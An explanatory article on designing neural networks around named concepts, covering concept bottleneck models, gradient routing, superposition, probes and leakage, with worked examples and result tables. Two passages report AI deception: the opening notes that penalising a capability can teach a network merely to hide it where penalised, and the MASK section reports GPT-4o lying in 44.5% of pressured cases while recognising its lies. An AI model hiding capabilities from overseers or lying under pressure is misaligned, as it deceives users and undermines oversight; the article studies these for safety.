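# Neural networks designed to decide through named concepts: concept bottlenecks, gradient routing and the question of scale

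## What it means to fix a concept's place in a network before training

A neural network is a program made up mostly of adjustable numbers, often billions of them, which a training procedure tunes until the program's outputs fit a body of data. Engineers choose the procedure and the data but not what any particular number will come to represent, so most work on understanding networks starts after training, when researchers search the network for traces of concepts. A concept is a unit of meaning that a person can name and recognise, such as "wing colour" or "risk". Two families of designs instead fix, before training, where in the network a given concept will sit. Concept bottlenecks make every prediction pass through a layer of named units. Gradient routing lets each piece of training data update only chosen parts of the network.

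Most of these designs are meant to control a few chosen properties of a network, not to make all of it understandable. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) argue in *Gradient Routing* that understanding the whole network is unnecessary, and that controlling its workings for "a limited set of safety-critical properties", such as dangerous knowledge and the ability to deceive, might be enough for strong assurances of safety. In a talk on the same work, also called *Gradient Routing*, Turner (2024) gave a reason for controlling where a capability forms instead of trying to stop it. Penalising a network for showing a capability can leave the capability in place and merely teach the network not to show it in the situations that carry the penalty. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), by Guide Labs, a company that builds language models around named concepts, likewise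 offers a "targeted guarantee" about specified questions and makes no claim about every neuron. Even this limited aim requires somebody to know in advance which properties matter and to be able to mark at least some examples of them.

### A network with four hidden units

A network small enough to work through by hand could predict a restaurant review's star rating from a list of its word counts. The network has four hidden units. Each unit multiplies the counts by its own set of numbers, called weights, and adds up the results. Its output, called its activation, is that sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The predicted rating is a weighted sum of the four activations. Units that work side by side on the same inputs form a layer, and a hidden layer is one that is neither the input nor the output.

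Suppose a review of a sushi bar produces the activations 0.5, 2, 0 and 1, and the final weights are 1, 1, −2 and 0.5. The prediction is 0.5 + 2 + 0 + 0.5 = 3 stars, but the reviewer gave 4. The training procedure calculates how fast the squared error would change if each weight in the network moved slightly. The gradient is the list of these rates, which are −1, −4, 0 and −2 for the four final weights. Subtracting a tenth of each rate from its weight gives new weights of 1.1, 1.4, −2 and 0.7, which raise the prediction to 4.05. The weights between the words and the hidden units are updated by the same principle, but this calculation leaves those changes out.

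After enough reviews the network predicts well. But what it learned from one sushi bar was spread across three of the four units, in proportion to how active each was, and nothing in the training procedure favours keeping it in one place.

### Language models, agents and compute

Language models follow the same pattern on a far larger scale. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the dominant architecture for language models, keeps a hidden state for each token. The hidden state is a list of numbers, often several thousand long, that starts as a learned code for the token. Every layer then adds something to it. An attention module adds information from other positions in the text. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on one position at a time. It expands the hidden state into a longer list, whose entries are the MLP neurons, applies a simple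 nonlinear function to each entry, and compresses the result back to the original length. The hidden state at any depth therefore equals the original token code plus everything the modules have added so far, which is why researchers also call it the residual stream (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

The output layer, at the top of the network, has one list of weights for each token in the vocabulary. It computes a token's score, called a logit, by multiplying each weight in that token's list by the matching entry of the hidden state and adding up the products. Tokens with higher logits get higher probabilities.

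Reinforcement learning trains a network without giving it correct answers to copy. An agent acts and receives a reward, a number that scores the outcome. The policy is the rule, here a network, that turns a situation into a probability for each possible action, and training makes actions that led to high reward more probable. The agent of Cloud and colleagues moves one step at a time on a five-by-five grid, where reaching a diamond gives a reward of 1 and reaching a ghost gives −1. This reward depends on what the agent reaches, not on why it went there, so an agent that seeks diamonds receives the same reward as one that heads for the nearest object whenever that object is a diamond.

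Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are individual additions and multiplications. A common rule of thumb is six FLOPs per weight per training token, so training a model with one billion weights on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Any restriction on a network may make it less capable, and a fair comparison trains the restricted and ordinary models with the same number of FLOPs.

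### Why ordinary training gives a concept no known address

One obstacle is that the hidden state has no preferred axes. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that one can apply an invertible transformation to the hidden state and reverse it in the weights that read that state. The network's behavior stays the same, but each entry now represents something different. MLP neurons are different because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. This makes concepts somewhat more likely to line up with neurons, but doesn't guarantee it.

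A further obstacle is superposition, in which a network stores more features, or properties of the input, than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Superposition causes interference, so reading one feature also picks up a little of its neighbours.

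*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an even smaller example of why storing features in overlapping combinations is often worth the errors it causes. Let a single number store two yes-or-no features as the first minus the second. A positive value then means the first is present, and a negative value means the second is. The code fails only when both occur together, because they cancel to zero, the same value as when neither is present. If each feature independently occurs in 5% of inputs, both occur in 0.25% of them, whereas a code that stored only one feature would miss the other in 5%. Most concepts are similarly rare. A restaurant review contains hundreds of things worth noticing, so training is likely to make four hidden units represent them in overlapping combinations.

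Researchers dispute how well this describes large language models. Barez and colleagues treat superposition there as a hypothesis, and note that neurons with several unrelated meanings can arise even in a network with room for every feature. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire went further and argued that researchers had largely misread the evidence for arbitrary mixing. For example, one well-known image neuron fires for foxes' faces and the fronts of cars, and Cammarata thinks it detects pointed shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a sample of 500 neurons from the language model GPT-2 XL, whereas a 2023 project with weaker tools had made sense of 1.7% of the whole network. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata's essay defines a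 single-meaning neuron too loosely, as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reported. Even if Cammarata is right, there is still a reason to fix a concept's place in advance, because otherwise a person has to find the neuron after training, and a second training run may well put the concept somewhere else.

### What a probe can show

Methods that look for concepts in a finished network are called post-hoc interpretability, and the simplest is the probe. A researcher freezes the network, records its activations on inputs that people have labelled, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Suppose one hidden unit in the restaurant network perfectly tracked whether a review mentions children, but its final weight were zero. A probe for "children" would score 100%,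 even though the unit had no effect on the predicted ratings.

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed that real networks can encode information their task does not require. The paper trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences with 78 to 83% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, and did about as well on models trained with mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from word embeddings trained earlier on other text. When the embeddings started out random, accuracy fell to between 60 and 63%. The models were small and of a kind that predates today's transformers, but the difference between containing information and using it is as much a matter of logic as of architecture.

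A failed probe also doesn't prove that a concept is absent. In the one-number code for two features, the best linear probe explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are, while a probe that treats positive and negative values separately recovers them almost perfectly. Shi and colleagues sort claims about a feature into six levels. The lowest is that the activations carry some information about the feature, and the highest is that an explanation built on it correctly predicts how the network would respond to changes that the explanation was not fitted to. Probes support claims at the lower levels. To show that a feature matters to the output, a researcher has to change the feature and see how the output responds.

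Guide Labs attributes the weakness of post-hoc methods to training, which rewards prediction and never creates the tidy variables those methods are meant to find. The company has an interest in this explanation because it builds the alternative, but the explanation does fit the tense experiment.

### A named variable and a reserved region

A bottleneck restricts what the prediction can be computed from. In the restaurant network, an engineer would name the four hidden units "good food", "good service", "noise" and "high prices", have people label a set of reviews for each, and train each unit to match its label while training the whole network to predict the rating. The final sum uses only these four activations. Suppose it starts from 3 stars, adds 2 for good food and 1 for good service, and subtracts 1 for noise and 0.5 for high prices. A review with good food and a noisy room gets 3 +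 2 − 1 = 4. If a person reads the review and finds that the room was in fact quiet, they can set "noise" to zero by hand, and the prediction becomes 5. This change is called an intervention, and it works because the review can affect the prediction only through the named units. Training doesn't guarantee that a unit measures only the concept it is named after, since a unit called "noise" may also pick up hints about, say, the kind of customer who complains of noise.

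Routing restricts which weights may learn from which data, without changing how the network makes a prediction. For the sushi review, with its true rating of 4, all four units still contribute to the prediction of 3. The engineer then discards the correction for the first three units and keeps it for the fourth. The final weights become 1, 1, −2 and 0.7, and the prediction moves only to 3.2. If every sushi review is handled this way, what the network learns from them should collect in the fourth unit, and an engineer who wants a network without that knowledge can delete the unit after training.

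The fourth unit might respond to raw fish, chopsticks, high bills or some blend of them, so its activation has no agreed meaning that a person could read or correct. The bottleneck gave a variable a named meaning, whereas gradient routing only reserved a region for sushi knowledge. But routing requires much less labelling, because people only have to recognise a sushi review, not list the components of sushi knowledge and label each one. The other three units may still learn about sushi, since reviews of fish restaurants could teach them much of the same material.

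### Topics, knowledge and values

The concept given a fixed place in the network can be a topic, a body of knowledge or a value. A topic is what a passage is about, and a reader can usually check it against the passage. A body of knowledge, such as virology, lets a model answer a range of questions correctly. The natural test is to delete the part of the network that should hold it and see which abilities disappear, since the knowledge has no single level that could be read as high or low. A value is an internal variable that governs which outcomes the model acts to bring about. To test for one, a researcher would have to alter it and see the model's choices shift accordingly, including in situations that nobody labelled.

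A model can have a concept of honesty without treating honesty as a value. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) collected 1,500 cases in which a model has some incentive to state a falsehood. They first established what each model "believed" by asking it neutral questions repeatedly, for instance about the US poverty rate in 2020. Then they raised the same matter in a setting that favoured a different answer, and counted a lie when the model's statement contradicted its belief. GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of cases. When the researchers afterwards took it out of the role and asked whether it had lied, its answers agreed with their labels 83.6% of the time. So the model could tell its honest statements from its dishonest ones fairly reliably, but it often lied anyway. Newer models have long since replaced the ones tested, but one example is enough to show that this can happen.

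Across 27 models, accuracy on the neutral questions rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure fell (−0.60). Ren and colleagues also trained two Llama 2 models to shift their activations in an honest direction, computed as the difference between a model's activations under honest and dishonest instructions. Honesty scores rose by 6.6 points in the smaller model and 13.1 in the larger. A written instruction to be honest raised them by 12.2 and 8.8 points. The direction evidently influences behaviour somewhat, but other influences often outweigh it.

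The one hint of something closer to a value was that models tended to lie less under pressure if they preferred honest outcomes to dishonest ones in a separate set of choices, such as returning a lost wallet over falsifying a financial report. This is a correlation between two kinds of behaviour across models, and it doesn't show where such a value might be located inside any of them.

Neither way of fixing a concept's place in a network is enough by itself to make the model act on the corresponding value. Suppose a language model's bottleneck has a unit named "honesty", trained with passages about honesty as its labelled examples. Turning that unit up might make the model write more about honesty without making it more truthful. A region reserved for examples of lying would collect whatever helps to predict them, which plausibly includes the ability to tell a lie from the truth. An honest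 model also needs that ability.

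## The 2020 concept bottleneck models: bird species and knee X-rays

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the bottleneck its usual name and current form, but the idea was older. In 2009, researchers had built systems that recognised faces and animals by first predicting attributes and then using only those attributes. Neural networks trained directly from pixels to answers soon overtook these systems, which left the impression that using named concepts reduces accuracy. Koh and colleagues tested that impression on grading arthritis in knee X-rays and identifying birds, two tasks in which specialists already reason through named features.

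### Two functions and three ways to train them

A concept bottleneck model consists of two functions. The first, g, takes an input x, such as an image, and outputs k concept activations, one for each named concept. The second, f, takes only those k numbers and outputs the prediction, so the whole model is f(g(x)). An engineer can turn almost any network into a concept bottleneck model by resizing a layer to k units and adding a loss term that trains each unit to match its concept label. Each training example therefore needs an input x, the correct concept values c and the correct answer y, but the trained model needs only x.

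Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Let L_Y be the loss on the final answer and L_C the loss on the concepts, added up over all k of them. Koh and colleagues compared three regimes:

- Independent training fits the two functions separately. It chooses g to minimise L_C(g(x), c) and f to minimise L_Y(f(c), y), so f learns from the true concept values.
- Sequential training fits g in the same way, then holds it fixed and chooses f to minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y), so f learns from g's guesses.
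- Joint training fits both at once, minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λL_C(g(x), c), where λ sets how much concept errors count.

With independent training, f learns only from true concept values, but in use it has to work from g's imperfect predictions. This training helps when a person supplies a true value, because f has learned how to use one. Sequential training lets f compensate for g's systematic mistakes, for instance by giving little weight to a concept that g detects badly. Joint training also lets the activations deviate from their labels wherever that improves the final answer. As λ approaches zero, the concept labels stop affecting training, and the result is an ordinary network with one narrow layer.

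### What the bottleneck cost in accuracy

The knee data came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative and contained 36,369 observations of 4,172 patients. The model predicted a severity grade from 0 to 3. Its ten concepts were graded signs such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint space in a particular part of the knee. The bird data, known as CUB, contained 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. In the table, the knee error is the root mean square error, roughly the typical distance between the predicted and true grades.

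| Model | Knee grade error | Bird species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Ordinary network also trained to predict the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The bottleneck did not worsen predictions on knee X-rays. On birds, the joint model was 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network, and the other two bottleneck models were more than six points less accurate. The network in the last row is arguably a fairer comparison, because it learned from the same concept labels but its answer did not have to pass through the concepts. The joint model was 3.7 points less accurate than that network on birds and about level with it on knees.

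The difference between the tasks makes sense because radiologists use signs like these ten to assign the severity grade, so the concepts contain most of what the answer depends on. On birds, the independent and sequential models got only 3.4% of attributes wrong, but with 112 attributes that is nearly four errors per photograph on average. The bird labels were also rough because each came from a single crowdworker who was not a birder, and some chose "red" where others chose "rufous". Koh and colleagues replaced these labels with the majority vote for each species. If most crows in the data were labeled as having black wings, every crow got that label, including any whose wings were out of sight.

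Concept labels can also save data. On knees, a sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the examples matched the ordinary network trained on all of them. Koh and colleagues analysed a simplified version in which every relationship is linear. As the number of examples grows, the bottleneck's excess error, divided by the ordinary model's, is at most

((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

where d is the number of input dimensions and σ_Y² and σ_C² are the variances of the noise in the answers and in the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input dimensions and answers ten times as noisy as the concepts, the bound is (0.1 + 1)/(10 + 1), or 0.1. So a short list of reliable concepts helps most when the answers themselves are unreliable.

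In another experiment, Koh and colleagues pasted each bird onto a new background. Each species had its own type of background during training, and the researchers shuffled these pairings at test time. The ordinary network then misidentified the species in 62.7% of images, compared with 48.2% for the joint bottleneck. Many species share attributes such as black wings, so the bottleneck had seen each attribute against many backgrounds. Koh and colleagues caution that the bottleneck might not have this advantage with a different set of concepts or a different kind of shift.

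The researchers also trained linear probes to read the bird attributes from an ordinary network that was already trained. The probes got 9.3% of attributes wrong, almost three times the bottleneck's rate. Training a network on specific concepts helps when people know in advance which ones they will want to read.

### Correcting a concept by hand

Suppose a knee model grades three signs from 0 to 3 and computes severity as 0.6 × narrowing + 0.5 × bone spurs + 0.2 × hardened bone. If the concept activations for one X-ray are 1, 2 and 1, the model predicts 0.6 + 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.8. If a radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and sets that activation to 0, the prediction falls to 0.8.

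The correction changes a number inside the model, not anything in the knee. It could improve the prediction even if the concept does not cause the disease. For example, swelling could help to predict arthritis without causing it.

f does have to use the number in the sense the radiologist intends. Joint training might settle on a scale where the spur unit outputs 4 for a grade-2 spur, with a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.5. Every prediction would stay the same, but a radiologist who saw a grade-2 spur and entered the true value, 2, would wrongly lower the predicted severity by half a grade.

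Koh and colleagues tested interventions with a simulated expert, a program that replaced the model's concept activations with the recorded labels. For the knee X-rays, it corrected the concepts in a fixed order, starting with those whose correction had helped most on separate data. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model was slightly the least accurate before any correction but the most accurate once all ten were corrected. A joint model with λ set very low got slightly worse when given the true values, much as in the spur example. For reasons Koh and colleagues could not explain, corrections also helped less when f was a single linear layer than when it was a small network, although the two had been about equally accurate beforehand.

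For birds, the program corrected related attributes together, since anyone who can see that a wing is red also knows it isn't black. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after several groups of corrections, partly because the program picked the groups at random. In the sequential and joint models, f received raw scores instead of probabilities, so there was no single correct value to enter for "present". The researchers entered a score near the top or bottom of each unit's usual range. Giving f probabilities made corrections work better but raised the joint model's error from 19.9% to 22.4%.

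These bird results are probably too favourable. Each correction came from the species-wide label, so it gave the model information about a typical member of the correct species, even if the individual bird looked different. Koh and colleagues limited the problem by correcting only attributes visible in the photograph. They acknowledge that the test still assumes that the expert never makes mistakes and that all members of a species look alike.

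### Attempts to recover the lost accuracy

A bottleneck loses accuracy when its concepts omit something the answer depends on. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, give an example from clothing images. If "tops" is a concept and the possible answers include T-shirt, pullover and shirt, knowing that a garment is a top isn't enough to identify which one it is.

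A model with a complete list of concepts can still fail because small errors in judging each concept add up. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues built a test in which a model checks finished Sudoku grids through 27 concepts, one for the validity of each row, column and block. A grid is valid only if every row, column and block is valid. A model that judges each concept correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would reject 24% of valid grids.

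The obvious remedy is a side channel, an unnamed path that carries further information to the answer. Koh and colleagues noted that this channel may carry its own version of a concept, so that correcting the named unit no longer fully controls how the concept affects the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, confirmed this for bottlenecks with extra unnamed units. Those models were accurate, but correcting their concepts barely changed their accuracy.

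Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed an alternative, concept embedding models, which use more numbers to represent each concept. For every concept, the network computes two vectors, or lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a probability p that the concept is present. It passes on p times the first vector plus (1 − p) times the second. If the model sets p at 0.1 for white wings and a person can see white wings, the person sets p to 1, and the network passes on only the "present" vector. During training, the procedure makes such corrections at random, a quarter of the time, so that f learns to respond to them.

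On celebrity photographs, this design was about five points more accurate than an ordinary network trained without concepts. But the task had 256 classes and only six yes-or-no concepts, which allow just 64 combinations, so the vectors must have carried much more than the presence or absence of those concepts. A person reading the probabilities would not see this extra information. This is a form of leakage, in which a concept unit carries information that its name does not cover.

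Kalampalikis and colleagues allow a side channel but limit its influence during training so that predictions still depend on the concepts. The model's designer also specifies which concepts may influence which answers, making a wrong answer easier to trace. The researchers report accuracy similar to that of ordinary networks, even when concepts are missing, and provide a measure of how much a prediction depends on the side channel.

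### Who labels the concepts

The work of labelling grows with the number of concepts. The original bird data has 312 attributes for each of its 11,788 photographs, or about 3.7 million labels, and few other datasets have nearly as many.

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, reduced the work required by starting from an already trained network. For each concept, they collected 50 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without, and fitted a linear boundary between the network's activations for the two groups. The direction perpendicular to that boundary represents the concept. A new image's concept activation is how far its activations extend in that direction, and a simple linear f uses these concept activations to make the prediction. The example images can come from a different dataset, so the task's own training data doesn't need concept labels.

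With eight concepts borrowed in this way, the bottleneck distinguished malignant skin lesions from benign ones almost as well as the original network. It ranked a malignant lesion above a benign one 94.7% of the time, compared with 96.3% for the original. On photographs of 100 kinds of everyday object, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0%, but adding a side channel raised it to 68.0%. This approach also gives up part of the original idea, because the network has formed its representation of the images before anyone names a concept.

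Text can replace the example images. CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, scores how well any phrase fits any picture. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues used CLIP to eliminate the need for human concept labels. They asked the language model GPT-3 to list the most important features for recognising each class, then filtered out long phrases, near-duplicates and phrases too close to a class name. They trained each unit to follow CLIP's scores for its phrase. The final layer used 25 to 35 concepts per class, few enough for a person to inspect.

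The method scaled to ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, where a bottleneck with 4,505 concepts classified 72.0% of images correctly, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network. On birds it got 74.3%, compared with 76.7%. *Language in a Bottle* (2022), which describes a similar method, reports that generating such phrases takes about $0.20 and five minutes per class, or roughly $200 for all of ImageNet. A more recent variant, in *Concepts from Representations* (2026), reverses the order by first extracting candidate concepts from a trained network and then using models that handle both images and text to describe and score them.

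### Both costs in 2026

Machine-made concept labels are a poor substitute for human ones. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, compared the concept activations of several bottlenecks with human labels, using a score that is 1 when every label is right. On birds, a bottleneck trained on all the human labels scored 0.86 for concepts and 0.69 for species, while the label-free design scored 0.48 and 0.67. The label-free design identified species almost as well, but its units were slightly worse than chance at ranking photographs that show an attribute above photographs that don't, so they mostly didn't measure what people mean by their names. On skin lesions, all three designs that relied on machine-made labels scored 0.42 for concepts, against 0.65 with full human labelling.

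Debole and colleagues propose a compromise in which experts label a few hundred images and a statistical method, the Gaussian process, extends those labels to images with similar activations. With 340 labelled images, 7% of the bird training set, the concept score was 0.82 or 0.89, depending on the image model used. On skin lesions it was about 0.67. Changing the image model also raised the species score from 0.80 to 0.88, so better image features may explain part of the method's lead over the fully labelled bottleneck. Still, the experiment suggests that a task like this needs only hundreds of images labelled by experts.

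Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, keep the machine-made labels but filter them by confidence. Their mathematical guarantee covers how relevant, comprehensive and varied the selected concepts are on average, measured by similarity scores from other models, but it doesn't limit how many of the labels are false.

The accuracy gap has narrowed, but some of the improvement is illusory. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* that many recent designs, including the label-free one, compute the concepts with one linear layer and the answer with another. Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one, so with enough concept units the bottleneck restricts nothing. Such models stayed above 85% accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet even when the "concepts" were random strings of letters.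 Tapli and colleagues insert a nonlinear step before the concept units so the choice of concepts affects accuracy again. They recover some of the lost accuracy by training the final layer to imitate an unrestricted classifier.

Much of the evidence also comes from the bird photographs. Skirzyński and colleagues counted 123 papers on these models since 2020 and found that 72 used them. They see no clear practical benefit from correcting a concept in the bird task, and argue that researchers should measure whether a bottleneck with human corrections beats an opaque model, or how much human work it saves.

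### Whether the concepts help people decide

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, replaced the simulated expert with 705 people in two experiments. In the first, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent. The model's six concepts, such as "time pressure" and "reply request", were partly a matter of opinion. In the second, 342 people sorted photographs of two similar sparrow species using six visible features, such as a striped chest.

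The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four conditions: no help, the model's answer alone, the answer with its concepts, or the answer with concepts that the participant could change. Everyone classified ten items, and the model was right on eight of them.

| Support | Emails classified correctly | Sparrows classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
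| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

In both experiments, people who saw concepts did significantly better than people without help, but not significantly better than people who saw only the model's answer. They barely beat the model's own 80% accuracy. The concepts did help when the model misjudged an email. In those cases, participants who could see the concepts but not edit them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the model's answer.

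Bogani and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion about editing, based on the participants who used it. About a third of those who could change concepts never did. Without them, accuracy on sparrows in that group rises to 86%, just significantly above the 79% for the answer alone (p = 0.049). Excluding people for what they did after random assignment weakens the comparison, since those who edited may have been more careful. The researchers reply that the same exclusion made no difference for emails, so carefulness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They conclude that editing helps when the task feels hard, the concepts are easy to see and people are willing to engage with them.

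Participants edited concepts that the model had wrong more often than those it had right. They changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the correct ones on sparrows, and 22% and 9% on emails. Even with six concepts on the screen, they left most of the model's concept errors uncorrected, whereas the simulated expert in the 2020 paper fixed every concept it looked at. Those who edited rated the model slightly lower than the answer-only group did on one question, whether it could outperform a novice.

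## Leakage: experiments on whether a concept unit carries only what its name says

Anyone who reads or corrects a concept unit assumes that its value reflects only the named concept, but training on concept labels doesn't guarantee this. A unit called "has wings" learns to score high when an animal has wings, but its exact score can still vary with anything else in the picture. The unit leaks when the prediction uses this extra information. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the usual design does not impose a true bottleneck because units can carry this extra information.

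### How one score can carry two messages

Suppose a model has to tell crows from ravens, and its only concept unit is "has wings". Every bird in the data has wings, so the true value of the concept is always 1 and doesn't help distinguish the two. But the first function, g, could output 0.81 for crows and 0.83 for ravens. If the second function, f, subtracts 0.82 and multiplies by 500, it gets −5 for crows and +5 for ravens, which correspond to a 0.7% and a 99.3% probability of a raven. A person looking at the unit would see only that the model gives a fairly high probability that the bird has wings.

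Joint training tends to find such codes because they barely raise the concept loss. A common concept loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the concept's true value. If every bird scored 0.82, this loss would average 0.1985. Splitting the scores into 0.81 and 0.83 raises it by less than 0.0001, while the loss on the final answer falls from 0.69 to below 0.01. The code also makes corrections unreliable. If a person confirms that a crow has wings and enters the true value of 1, f computes 500 × 0.18 = 90 and gives "raven" a probability of almost 1.

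*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information about the answer y that the predicted concept ĉ still provides once the true concept c is known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

H is entropy, the average remaining uncertainty in bits. If crows and ravens are equally common, someone who knows only that the bird has wings has 1 bit of uncertainty about which it is. Seeing the unit's score removes that uncertainty, so the unit leaks 1 bit.

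These quantities are hard to estimate when a concept's representation is a long list of numbers. Kalampalikis and colleagues use a simpler measure, the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy possible from the true concepts, or zero if the difference is negative. The crow model would score 50 percentage points. This measure misses leakage when the true concepts are enough to determine every answer, because the best possible accuracy from them is then 100 percent and the measure is zero however much the units leak.

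### Concepts that should not have been enough

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, retrained the knee X-ray model with only one of its ten concepts at a time. A predictor given the true value of that concept had an error of 0.59 to 0.80 grades, depending on the concept. The jointly trained bottleneck had an error of 0.44 to 0.50, close to its 0.42 with all ten concepts, so its single unit must have carried far more information than the concept it was named after.

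Independent training, in which f learns only from true concept values, gave errors of 0.58 to 0.79, much closer to those of the true concepts. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training might be the only regime that works as intended. They also made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a unit. On bird photographs, the "wing pattern" unit responded to the whole bird under both joint and independent training. They caution that saliency methods may not suit this task.

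Leakage can occur even when g never sees the answers during training, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. The task was to say whether a digit was odd or even, and the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no" and could not help with the task. They trained g on these concepts alone, froze it, and then trained f on its outputs. The model classified 69% of digits correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

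This training did not reward g for encoding whether a digit was odd or even. But g's probability that an image is a 4 depends on how far the image lies from g's decision boundary, so differently shaped digits receive different probabilities. The "is a 4" output had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied. That direction alone was enough to correctly classify 86% of the digits as odd or even.

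Mahinpei and colleagues next replaced the named concepts with meaningless ones. Each concept recorded which side of a randomly placed plane an image fell on, with the image treated as a point with one coordinate per pixel. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, now with only the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from true yes-or-no values | Accuracy from graded scores |
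|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network working directly from the pixels reached 99%. In the middle column, the true values carry the information, so the result is not leakage by the formal definition. A bottleneck without leakage can therefore be accurate even if its concepts mean nothing to a person.

In another experiment, the answer depended on three independent yes-or-no concepts and was "yes" if at least two were true. Mahinpei and colleagues gave the model units for only two of them. When those two agree, they determine the answer, and when they disagree, "yes" and "no" are equally likely, so the best possible accuracy from these two concepts alone is 75%. The jointly trained bottleneck exceeded 90%. Each of its two units also carried information about the missing third concept.

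A third, unnamed unit, added to draw that information out of the named ones, didn't reliably learn the missing concept, and the named units still carried some of it. Forcing the concepts' representations to be uncorrelated didn't stop leakage either, because two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. For example, if x is as likely to take any value as its negative, x and x² have zero correlation, although x completely determines x².

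### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to round every concept to yes or no before passing it to f. In the crow example, 0.81 and 0.83 both become 1, so the difference between them can no longer encode extra information. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts carried no information about the answer. Graded scores gave high accuracy, and rounding reduced it to about 50%, as expected for uninformative concepts.

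*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) measured the drawback on two tasks whose concepts determine the answer. One used the bird data, and the other used hospital records to predict a warning score from 0 to 15 through 22 concepts such as "severe fever". The first column of results shows the share of bird photographs for which the model got all 112 attributes right.

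| Model | All bird attributes right | Bird species right | Hospital score right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded, joint training, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% | 48.0% |
| Graded, joint training, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% | 47.9% |
| Yes-or-no | 68.0% | 79.5% | 46.6% |
| Yes-or-no, predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% | 48.5% |

The second model hardly ever got a full set of attributes right but still identified 82% of the birds. When a person corrected the jointly trained models' concepts, their predictions quickly got worse, and the models still made mistakes after the person had supplied the true value of every concept.

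Rounding lowered accuracy on birds by about three points. Havasi and colleagues traced part of this loss to g predicting each concept separately. An animal can't have both fur and scales, but separate predictions may give some probability to that combination. In their alternative, g predicts the concepts one after another, taking the earlier ones into account. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, and corrections worked better than in any other model. Training took roughly five times as long on birds and seven times as long on the hospital data. The comparison somewhat favors the yes-or-no models on birds, because their f was a small network while the graded models had a single linear layer.

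Rounding also doesn't fully prevent leakage. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) points out that yes-or-no concepts can still pass on unintended information if many of them are irrelevant to the task, as the random planes were.

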